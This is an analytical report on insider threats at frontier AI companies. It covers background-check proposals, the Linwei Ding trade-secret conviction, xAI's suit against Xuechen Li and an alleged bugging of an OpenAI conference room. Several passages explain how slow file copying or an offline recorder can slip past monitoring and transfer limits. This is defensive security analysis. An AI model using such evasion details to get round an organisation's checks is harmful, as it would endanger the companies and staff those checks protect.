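Only people at level 5 may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and even they may not enter alone. Operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of whom is a custodian.

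The draft's intervals for repeat checks are surprisingly long. They are 13 months for custodians and 18 months for the lowest level, although RAND asked for screening every six months at SL3, which is meant to stop much weaker attackers. Continuous monitoring may justify the longer intervals, since a warning sign triggers a new check at any time. The two intervals are also strangely close, so a receptionist would be rescreened almost as often as someone who guards the weights.

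Asking all staff for a Private SF-86 seems excessive and could create a new risk, because the form gathers material that a blackmailer would want, such as debts and foreign ties. RAND notes that hackers based in China used a contractor's stolen credential to get into the US government's personnel office, in a breach that affected tens of millions of SF-86 records. A company that collected the forms from all its staff would create a similar target on a smaller scale.

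Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that there are limits to what a company can learn by itself. They call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, but leave open whether it is strong enough for SL5 without government involvement.

### The case for government help with checks

In their section on enhanced background checks in *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker and colleagues argue that commercial checks miss the weaknesses a foreign intelligence service would exploit. A search of criminal records and past jobs will not reveal that an engineer is deep in debt, has a relative whom a hostile state could threaten, or meets regularly with an intelligence officer.

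A clearance investigation covers finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and it may include a polygraph test. Investigators also have legal powers that employers lack. A false answer on a government form can be a crime, while an applicant who gives one to an employer will usually lose only the job.

The paper gives two options. The government could extend its clearance process to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or it could support tailored investigations that use parts of that process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence services, without granting a clearance.

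Full clearances would also let staff read classified warnings about threats to their company and let the company bid for classified work. But the company would need government sponsorship, specialist security officers and a clearance for its premises. Many of its best researchers are also foreign nationals, who would be difficult to clear.

For most developers, tailored checks look more practical. They could start with the few people who handle weights, without turning an AI company into a defence contractor. They would still depend on the government, because a private investigator cannot search intelligence files. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests that officials keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation about access. This would protect the government's sources, but the company could not judge the quality of the evidence, and a rejected employee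 would find it hard to contest. Neither option would be reliable on its own, since spies have passed full clearances.

Background checks received a middling score in *AI Security Priorities*. Fourteen experts at a workshop rated the importance of each proposal from 1 to 5, and the ratings were converted to a scale from -10 to 100, on which a 4 counts for 10 and a 5 for 100. Background checks averaged 24, so at most about three in ten raters gave them a 5. They ranked outside the top ten, and the highest-rated proposal, a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, averaged 47. Opinions on background checks also varied more than they did for the average proposal.

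The idea did better on cost-effectiveness, where it ranked eleventh. This score is importance divided by the effort required and by the number of existing projects plus one. The paper lists the idea as tenth because the table leaves out a higher-ranked proposal on auditing. These results are evidence only that a small group of experts considered enhanced checks fairly good value, not that the checks work.

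The authors disclose commercial interests. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, two of the three authors who work for Irregular, co-founded the firm and own part of it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The disclosure lists the recommendations that could bring the firm business: expert attacks to test defences, audits, security standards and public-private partnerships, but background checks are not among them. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias in the methods and recommendations.

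The overlap between authors may matter more than the money. Lahav co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, and that report's lead author, Sella Nevo, is a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*. The SL5 draft thanks Omer Nevo and Gekker for their contributions. Agreement among the three documents that developers need deeper vetting should therefore count as rather less than three independent opinions.

### North Korean workers and the identity check

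A deeper investigation is sometimes the wrong remedy, as with North Korean IT workers who win remote jobs under stolen identities. An accomplice in the United States runs a "laptop farm", a house full of employers' computers. The workers control these computers from abroad so that they appear to log in from inside the country.

In July 2025, a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for running a laptop farm that helped North Korean IT workers pose as US-based staff. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, placed workers at 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. A month earlier, the department had described a similar scheme in which someone overseas accessed export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

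KnowBe4, a US company that trains other firms' staff in security, hired a North Korean worker in 2024 after four video interviews and a clean background check. The applicant had used a real person's stolen identity and a photograph altered with AI. The company noticed only when the new employee's laptop began loading malware.

A clearance-style investigation might well have found nothing wrong either, because it too would have examined the identity's real owner. The company can tie the applicant to the documents by meeting them, comparing their face with a passport, and handing over the laptop in person instead of posting it. It can also check that the person who turns up for work is the one it interviewed.

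These steps are cheap, and the company should apply them to everyone. The North Korean schemes mostly target ordinary remote jobs for the wages, so a developer that verified identity only for its most sensitive posts would leave most of the targeted jobs unchecked.

Identity checks don't detect a spy who applies under their own name. RAND warns that a state can train people for sensitive jobs before choosing a target, since many employers look for similar qualifications. Such a candidate may have a real degree, a real career and a valid passport. Investigating the candidate's contacts and finances has some chance of revealing their link to the state, so a few roles justify a much deeper check.

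### A worked example

Just Security proposes three grades of vetting for foreign employees of US developers. Most staff would get basic screening. People who query unreleased models, or test whether they can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would also get a review of their foreign contacts, travel and business ties. The few who can move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face a detailed questionnaire, a review of their finances and loyalties, and continuous vetting. The design need not be limited to foreigners, since Americans can sell secrets too.

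Suppose a company has 2,000 staff. Of these, 1,300 use only released products, 600 query unreleased models, and 100 can move raw weights or give themselves permission to do so. The company builds restricted tools that let 80 of the 100 do their jobs without raw access, then moves them to the middle group. All the figures here are invented.

| Group | Checks | Yearly cost per person | Before the cut | After the cut |
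|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most staff | Proof of identity, criminal records, past jobs, sanctions lists | $100 | 1,300 people, $130,000 | 1,300 people, $130,000 |
| Those who query unreleased models | The same, plus foreign contacts, travel and business ties | $1,000 | 600 people, $600,000 | 680 people, $680,000 |
| Those who can move raw weights | The same, plus finances, interviews and continuous vetting | $15,000 | 100 people, $1,500,000 | 20 people, $300,000 |
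| Total | | | $2,230,000 | $1,110,000 |

The cut halves the vetting bill, but that saving is a poor reason to make it. If each of the 80 researchers costs the company $500,000 a year and the new tools waste 3% of their time, the company loses $1.2 million, more than it saves on vetting.

The better reason to limit access is that it leaves fewer people able to steal the weights. Suppose that each person with raw access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing them in a given year. With 100 such people, the chance of at least one theft is about 9.5% a year. With 20, it is about 2%. To get the same result while leaving all 100 with access, the company would need a check that stopped four out of five future thieves. That would be hard to achieve, given how little evidence there is for any method of spotting them.

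The calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of cutting access because it treats thieves as turning up at random. A foreign intelligence service chooses its targets, and if only 20 people can move the weights, it will concentrate on those 20. Each of them is then more likely to be targeted than before, so part of the money saved should go towards vetting and protecting them.

### Does cutting access do more than checking people?

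Limiting access probably does protect the model weights, because it works regardless of a person's motives. Some of RAND's experts said the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or not worth the drawbacks.

The caps are hardest to apply to research. Engineers who serve a finished model to customers only need to send it text and receive text back, but interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a model produces its answers, examine its weights. RAND concedes that popular interpretability and debugging software gives full access to the weights, so it fits none of the arrangements RAND recommends. A company could put these researchers in an isolated room, but RAND expects this to be costly and hard to scale.

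The SL5 draft is stricter. It bans interactive coding wherever the weights are directly accessible, and requires the company to test and sign every program before it runs there. A researcher who normally changes a few lines, looks at the result and tries again might need days for work that used to take a morning. Some of this research tests whether models are safe, so slowing it down hinders safety work as well as commercial work.

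Restricted tools can also fail in ways that are easy to miss. RAND gives the example of a function that returns one chosen weight. Anyone who can call it repeatedly can copy the whole model. The company therefore needs reviewers who understand both security and machine learning, and the people who build and approve the tools belong in the most closely vetted group.

Restricting access protects know-how least. The 80 researchers who lost raw access in the example still know how the company trained its model, because they need that knowledge to do their jobs. Dividing projects up can reduce how much each researcher knows, but it makes collaboration somewhat harder.

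## Google: the engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. This is probably the best-documented theft by an employee of a frontier developer. It gives little reason to rely on a background check at hiring, because Ding had worked at Google for about three years before he started copying files, and his known ties to companies in China began at about the same time as the copying.

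### What he could reach and what he took

Ding moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He became a permanent resident in 2021. Google employed him to help develop its supercomputing data centres, and the job gave him access to confidential documents about how they worked.

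The jury found that he had stolen secrets about the hardware and software Google uses to train and run large models. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft* lists the designs of Google's own AI chips and its graphics-processor systems, the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card.

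The stolen files documented infrastructure and contained no model weights, so nobody could have used them to run a Google model. They might have helped a company build a data centre for training its own models, if it also had the chips, the money and enough good engineers.

The Justice Department says the engineer stole more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*, from Courthouse News, gives the government's total for everything he transferred as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. The 2,000-page figure apparently covers only the documents that prosecutors treated as secrets.

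Rules that focus on model weights are poorly suited to this case. The EU code's vetting clause would not cover an engineer who had access to the documents Ding stole but not to the weights.

### How the outside ties developed

Most of the dates below come from the indictments, as reported in NTD's *Former Google Engineer Faces New Charges Over Alleged Theft of AI Secrets* and NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*.

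| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Ding joins Google |
| 21 May 2022 | He begins moving files to a personal cloud account |
| June 2022 | Rongshu, a young Beijing technology company, offers him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | He stays in China and meets investors on Rongshu's behalf |
| 2 May 2023 | The year of uploads ends |
| May 2023 | He founds his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai |
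| November 2023 | He pitches Zhisuan to investors in Beijing |
| December 2023 | He downloads the files to his own computer and resigns |

According to prosecutors, Ding did not tell Google about either company. They also alleged that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his identification card several times to make it look as if Ding was at the office.

### How Google found out

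Google had guards, cameras, badge controls and a system that monitored and logged certain data transfers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* of March 2024. For about eighteen months, none of these measures exposed the engineer.

In early December 2023 Google noticed that Ding had uploaded more files, this time to a second personal account. He told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the material. He did not mention the earlier uploads. He resigned on 26 December.

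Three days later Google learned that he had appeared at the Beijing investor event as Zhisuan's chief executive. It suspended his access, searched his past network activity and found that he had copied files for a year.

The alert in December worked, but it caught only the last part of the theft. Google discovered the rest after learning about a public speech by Ding. The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026) places the speech at the showcase of MiraclePlus, a well-known start-up programme. If Ding had been more secretive, he might have left with everything.

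The investigator's interview with the engineer looks like the main missed opportunity. Google had just caught him sending confidential files to a private account, and it already held the records that would later expose him. Searching his history then would have taken little effort and would not have depended on whether he was telling the truth.

### The verdict, and what remains of it

On 29 January 2026, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported. Seven counts were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would.

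Ding's lawyers argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, and that prosecutors had not shown that he meant to use them for his company or for China. The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, let the theft convictions stand. In his order, he found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026).

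In August Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts on which the jury had convicted him, mainly because of the dates. Prosecutors had told the jury that the theft ran from May 2022 to April 2023, but their evidence of dealings with Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria saw no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. He thought the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had come to want to "make money off the Chinese government".

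Prosecutors interpreted the same events differently, pointing to Ding's application to a state-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, in which he offered to help China reach an international level of computing power. They also argued that he could have planned to work with state bodies as early as May 2022. The Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported in October that the Justice Department is appealing his acquittal on espionage charges. Ding is appealing his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

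Atkins (2026) reported in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* that prosecutors wanted nearly six years in prison. The defence asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria imposed 12 months less a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Chhabria considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

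That is still a fairly small penalty compared with the money a successful AI start-up can raise. But Ding's lawyers told the court that Zhisuan is defunct, that he will never again hold a position of trust at a technology company, and that he may have to leave the United States.

In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. It said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

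### What a check in 2019 could have found

A background check at hiring would probably have found nothing useful. Ding's American degree and past jobs were real, and he applied under his own name. The public record contains no outside tie from before 2022. Rongshu made its offer three years after he joined Google, and Zhisuan did not exist when he was hired.

A deeper investigation, like those governments run for security clearances, would have covered Ding's foreign contacts. It would presumably have turned up family and friends in China, as it would for most engineers who grew up there. A company that rejected people for having such contacts would lose many honest employees, and the evidence at trial gave no reason to think that they had led Ding to steal.

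The judge's view of the motive also matters for the proposal that officials check applicants against intelligence files. Those checks might identify a recruit who has a handler, but they are much less likely to identify a software engineer who decides some years later that he wants to be a chief executive.

Developers should still check new staff. Planted applicants are a different problem, and a company that kept one out would have no trial as evidence that its checks worked.

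### Which later measures bore on the case

Repeat checks might have helped, depending on how often they happened and what they covered. The uploads lasted a little over 11 months. A check every six months, as RAND recommends for people with sensitive access, would have fallen within that period at least once. Under the 13-month interval in the draft SL5 standard, the whole theft could have happened between two checks.

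But a search of criminal records would have found nothing each time. A search of Chinese company registers might have found Zhisuan, which Ding founded in the month the uploads ended. His work for Rongshu may have left no public trace while he was copying the files.

Declaring outside interests depends on honesty, and Ding was not honest. A duty to declare still has some value because an employer can act on a concealed job without having to prove theft. If Google had learned of the Rongshu role in the summer of 2022, it would have had a reason to check Ding's transfers when he had been making them for only a few weeks.

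*Travel reporting* would have shown a stay of about five months in China. That alone is weak evidence, since people visit their families and sometimes work from abroad. It would have been stronger evidence alongside an undeclared job or a record of uploads, which is a reason for one team to see all three. When Ding left for China in October 2022, he had already been copying files for five months.

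*Alerts on copying* target the theft most directly, but they are hard to set well. The 1,255 documents average fewer than four a day over the whole period, which could easily pass for ordinary work. An alert triggered only by a sudden bulk transfer might never go off, so a company also has to track the total copied over time and where the files are going.

Data transfer limits designed to protect model weights would not have helped much either. At 100 kilobytes a page, which is a high estimate, 14,000 pages come to 1.4 gigabytes. RAND suggests an allowance of one gigabyte a month for researchers who work with weights, so Ding could have taken all the pages within two months without exceeding it.

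Google could also have let fewer people open the documents, though the trial material does not make clear how many of the documents Ding needed for his job.

### xAI and Xuechen Li

The second case involves a competing company rather than a foreign state. Xuechen Li, an engineer, joined Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in 2024 and worked on its chatbot, Grok. In August 2025 xAI sued him in a federal court in California. According to its complaint, he copied confidential files about Grok in July 2025, after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI stock. The company also alleged that he tried to hide the copying and that he admitted it at a meeting in August.

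In early September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The order protected xAI while the case proceeded, but did not decide whether the company's account was true. No court had found Li liable at that stage. xAI wrote its complaint to win an order against him, and it gives only one side, so it deserves much less weight than the facts a jury accepted about Ding.

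If the story is right, a check at hiring would not have helped xAI any more than it would have helped Google, because the job offer that supposedly prompted the copying came the year after Li joined. Financial checks look for people in debt, but Li had just received several million dollars. A search for links to foreign intelligence services would have been irrelevant to a move between two Californian companies.

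Google had longer to react than xAI did. Ding copied files for most of a year and stayed at Google for months afterwards, while xAI's allegations concern a few days around a resignation. Even a check every six months would very likely miss something that quick, so the useful measures are an immediate alert and closer attention to the files of anyone who is leaving. A large sale of stock might be one reason to look, although many employees sell stock for ordinary reasons, such as buying a house.

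### Timing and motive

Both cases fit Martin and Mercer's observation that most known insiders formed their intentions after joining. But two cases, one of them only alleged, cannot show how often this happens. They also come from court records, which cover the people whom companies catch and choose to pursue.

These cases support the fairly narrow conclusion that a new opportunity can make an employee a risk even when nothing in his past suggests it, and that the opportunity need not involve a government. A developer that vetted mainly for foreign ties would have had little reason to investigate Li, and even a thorough check of Ding in 2019 could have revealed nothing about what he would do in 2022. The developer would have done better to search a year or more of an employee's past file transfers as soon as he resigned or set off an alert. Google had those records for Ding when it interviewed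 him but did not search them until three weeks later.

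## OpenAI: the hidden recorder and security after hiring

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in a San Francisco conference room that executives use. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October. He has pleaded not guilty to one charge of illegally intercepting conversations and is due to stand trial in January. If prosecutors are right, he recorded people who had permission to open secret files and did not need that permission himself.

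### What prosecutors allege

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI in July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he wrapped the recorder in toilet paper and plugged it into the television's USB port on about 28 September. He was not authorized to enter the room or join meetings there, where executives often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

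The hardware was a small microcontroller with a microphone that sells for $24 on Amazon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*. OpenAI called the device sophisticated, presumably referring to its software. According to a court memorandum covered in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office was in contact with*, prosecutors said the accused engineer had encrypted the memory card and altered the device so that no data could pass between it and the television. A recorder that stores sound on its own card sends nothing over the company's network, so software that watches for stolen files would not detect it.

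Prosecutors also allege that he used his wife's account with an AI chatbot to research how to start a recording when someone spoke and how to encrypt the card. At work, he allegedly asked an internal AI tool about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. The tool was OpenAI's Codex, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a summary of a Financial Times report. He allegedly also asked it about OpenAI's meetings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and with the Saudi communications ministry, whose officials visited the office on 9 September.

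The original complaint contained no recordings. OpenAI had recovered no files from the memory card, though the charge covers attempts to intercept speech as well as successful ones. In November, prosecutors told the court they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. Dozens came from meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*. He had allegedly kept AI-generated transcripts, renamed the recordings to describe their content and uploaded some to Dropbox. Prosecutors said the recordings totaled more than 160 hours and at least one captured a meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government.

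These figures suggest that OpenAI reacted more slowly than it first appears. It found the recorder about two days after someone installed it, but a device planted on 28 September cannot have captured meetings earlier that month. Prosecutors say that Alfozan's phone held photographs of at least one other hidden recorder and of electronic equipment in other meeting rooms. If so, the secret recording went on for about three weeks before anyone noticed.

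### How OpenAI traced the device

A routine check turned up the listening device, according to Antena 3's summary. OpenAI then used its own AI models to study the device and identify who had planted it, according to the company's statement in The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. It is hard to tell how much the models contributed because OpenAI did not answer the Los Angeles Times' request for more detail.

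The evidence in the complaint comes from fairly ordinary investigation. The room had no camera in September, but cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near it almost a dozen times that month. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and on 5 October it recorded him coming in and looking behind the television. In the same period, staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder.

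The bag was luck, which a company cannot plan for. Searching rooms is more reliable, but its success depends on timing. If a company searches a room every 14 days and someone plants a recorder at a random moment, the recorder will run for a week on average before the next search. Searches may never catch someone who removes the recorder before the next one. Prosecutors say Alfozan's notes suggested that he meant to retrieve the devices before he left the company.

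### One charge, and no spying charge

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail on 19 October. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, and that the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay his whole bond. Tse compared the offer to a blank cheque and asked whether Alfozan would be risking anything of his own.

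The indictment of 27 October contained only that charge, which carries up to five years in prison. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or theft of trade secrets, or charged any foreign government.

At the latest hearing, on 24 November, Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. According to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, he was to pay half, and three old friends were to guarantee the rest. He must wear a GPS ankle monitor, obey a curfew and stay in the Northern District of California. The trial is set to begin on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

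Tse released him because the case was narrow. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. A week earlier, prosecutors had told the court they knew of no evidence of spying, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government. But at the hearing, one of them said investigators had found trade-secret material on the engineer's computer. The two statements are compatible, because possession alone does not prove theft. Prosecutors would also have to show that he intended to benefit someone other than the owner.

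His lawyers deny that he has any special or covert ties to the Saudi government, and they describe him as a tinkerer whose curiosity went too far. They say he booked the flight before the investigation, was about to start parental leave, and had an interview for US citizenship scheduled for 6 November. His wife's permission to stay in the United States was about to run out. The lawyers told the judge that some of the electronic devices investigators found in his home monitor heat, water use and the cat's litter box.

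Neither side's fuller story is easy to accept yet. Recording, transcribing and filing dozens of meetings, if he did it, seems like a lot of work for a curious hobbyist. But prosecutors have not publicly shown that he gave any recordings to anyone. They have also left his motive open. In a filing quoted in Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026), they suggested that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both.

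OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring about the weights, but OpenAI made the statement before prosecutors reported the recordings on his computer. The statement also does not cover confidential conversations, which the recorder was meant to capture.

### Ties that a deeper check might have found

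A standard commercial check would probably have cleared Alfozan. He had no criminal record, held degrees from MIT and Berkeley, had worked at Meta for five years, and had been a permanent resident of the United States since 2020.

A clearance-style investigation would have had more evidence to examine on Alfozan than on Linwei Ding, whose known outside ties began only after Google hired him. RAED Ventures, an investment firm in Riyadh, lists Alfozan as a venture partner, and he joined at about the same time as a Saudi prince. His lawyers say he travelled to and from Saudi Arabia 20 times in five years. In a podcast interview, he said he wanted to build up expertise in America and eventually go home, as he said the crown prince had advised him to do in 2016.

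Prosecutors also say that he frequently exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026. The royal urged him to join a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia, and he allegedly agreed but said he would wait until his OpenAI stock vested. His initial stock grant was worth $2.2 million.

Prosecutors have in mind the case of Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee whom a jury found guilty in 2022 of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to identify critics on the platform. A second former employee accused of helping them, Ali Alzabarah, left the United States before prosecutors could charge him. Those cases make Saudi recruitment of technology workers a reasonable concern, but they are not evidence about Alfozan. One of his lawyers has asked people not to draw conclusions from his nationality.

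It's unclear what OpenAI should have done with this information in July 2025, assuming it was all available by then. Much of it was public and described legal conduct. Many engineers visit their home country, advise companies there and talk about returning. FBI agents with access to his phone and laptop have not produced a spying charge, so an employer's investigator would have had little chance of predicting one. The alleged recordings also began more than a year after he joined.

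Such information would be more useful for setting conditions than for rejecting the applicant. OpenAI was meeting Saudi officials and a Saudi state-backed company, so an engineer with a role at a Riyadh investment firm had a possible conflict of interest even if he meant no harm. The company could require staff to declare such roles and keep anyone who has one away from documents about those deals. This is a much smaller step than excluding foreign staff, which some now propose, and it would apply equally to an American with money in a Saudi fund.

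### Years of warnings from staff

Some former employees were not surprised by the arrest, according to a Reuters investigation published by NDTV. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Employees took their complaints to senior leaders and the board. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

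Their main complaint was that any one person could read too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, or "monorepo", so anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own job. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a site for storing code, and on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

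A shared repository lets engineers reuse each other's work, and a fix in one place reaches everyone. OpenAI's was also so large and complicated that an intruder might once have struggled to find anything valuable in it. AI agents can now search that much material, so the company can no longer count on the repository's size and complexity for protection.

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo entitled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He worried that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Later that year an outside hacker took details about GPT-4, and Aschenbrenner shared the memo with some board members. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. That limits the damage somewhat, but it also supports the complaint that too much was open to all staff.

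Hacktron AI, a security firm, said that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. From there they reached some internal systems, including the monorepo. OpenAI thanked them and said it had reduced the risk of similar attacks. The researchers did not need an insider's help, but they benefited from the same broad access that worried the staff.

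OpenAI replied to Reuters that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict controls. It said the monorepo does not contain all of the company's code or critical details of its models, and that the weights are not there. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly.

OpenAI's reply and the staff's account can both be true, because a company can guard its weights closely while leaving much of its know-how in code and messages that many employees can read. Reuters relied on anonymous sources, and some of their complaints concern past practice, so the investigation is better evidence of how OpenAI worked in 2023 than of how it works today. But the company was still making large changes in 2026. One of Reuters' sources said that in August, before anyone found the recorder, a senior executive moved a quarter of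 OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure.

Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, blamed competition, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. Outsiders have no good way to settle this because OpenAI does not publish how many people can read what.

### The limits of OpenAI's 2025 changes

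OpenAI had already tightened its rules in 2025, the year Alfozan joined. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, describes "information tenting". Only employees cleared for a project may work on it, and they may discuss it only with each other. The company had used this practice for its o1 model, known internally as "Strawberry". It also introduced biometric access controls and stricter entry rules at data centres, and kept internal systems offline unless someone approved an internet connection.

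These measures are well suited to protecting weights. A thief can't easily send a file of several terabytes out of a system that has no internet connection. Tents also reduce how much of a training recipe any one engineer learns, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend for protecting know-how.

A hidden microphone gets around the tents. The rules may limit a discussion to ten people, but a recorder in the room lets someone else hear it. Executives' meetings are especially valuable to record, and more so the better the tents work, because a company that divides its knowledge among many teams has to bring it together somewhere to make decisions.

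The alleged conduct went through several stages, and different controls bear on each.

| Alleged step | What could prevent or expose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking an internal AI tool about executives' rooms and Saudi meetings | Limits on what the tool will retrieve for each job; review of unusual queries | Many such questions are innocent |
| Entering the executive conference room | A locked door that records who enters | Staff hold doors open for colleagues |
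| Leaving a recorder behind the television | Cameras, frequent searches, blocked USB ports | A battery-powered recorder needs no port |
| Storing and transcribing the audio on a personal laptop | Very little | The employer cannot see the laptop |

Controlling entry to the room looks like the cheapest improvement. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, according to the complaint, but a booking rule does not physically keep anyone out. Cameras recorded Alfozan near the room repeatedly in September, and apparently nobody had a reason to look at the footage until the recorder turned up. A log of everyone who entered without a booking would have been short enough for someone to read each week.

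The AI tool is a newer problem. An employee who wanted to know which OpenAI officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers once had to search calendars and messages one by one, or ask a colleague who might wonder why. An internal assistant can find the answer in seconds by searching everything the employee has permission to read. This makes excessive permissions more dangerous than they used to be, but using the assistant also leaves a written record of the employee's questions, and prosecutors are now relying on that record.

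A company could set alerts for such questions, but some would be false alarms. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and hosted a round table that the Saudi communications minister attended in September, so he had an obvious innocent reason to be curious about the minister's visit. A reviewer who saw only his queries might reasonably have dismissed them, but one who could also see repeated visits to a restricted room would have had more reason to ask about them.

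### Hiring spy-catchers

AI companies are building counterintelligence teams to detect and disrupt spying, often by recruiting from government agencies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence as companies* (Ma, 2026) gives hiring figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, hired 16 in 2026.

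Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year, so Anthropic's 33 recruits from 2026 probably cost between $6.6 million and $16.5 million in annual salaries. That is a serious commitment, though small compared with what a frontier developer spends on computing. Some of the growth may also reflect new titles for work that security staff already did, since Revelio told Reuters that companies have begun to advertise such roles more explicitly.

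The companies have also appointed former intelligence officials as directors and advisers. Paul Nakasone, who used to run the US National Security Agency (NSA), joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee in June 2024. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, who led cybersecurity at the NSA. They know how foreign intelligence services operate, but day-to-day detection work, such as reviewing door logs, depends on more junior hires, such as the senior global security investigator OpenAI was advertising for in November.

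Unlike a hiring check, counterintelligence staff can follow a foreign intelligence service's current interests, warn the employees it is most likely to approach, and connect small signs from different parts of the company. Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, a former CIA officer at the consultancy Control Risks, told Reuters that companies value such staff for spotting both employees who steal secrets and outsiders who try to blackmail or coerce employees. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, says demand for experienced people now exceeds supply.

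### Teaching staff to recognise an approach

Much of the advice concerns strangers who are not what they seem. Marinis-Yaqub teaches executives that an apparently chance meeting at a gym or coffee shop may be a spy's attempt to befriend, blackmail or recruit them. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that an approach rarely starts with a request for secrets. It may begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app. He lists several warning signs:

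- a relationship that moves unusually fast
- repeated questions about sensitive business
- requests to meet influential colleagues
- encouragement to keep things secret

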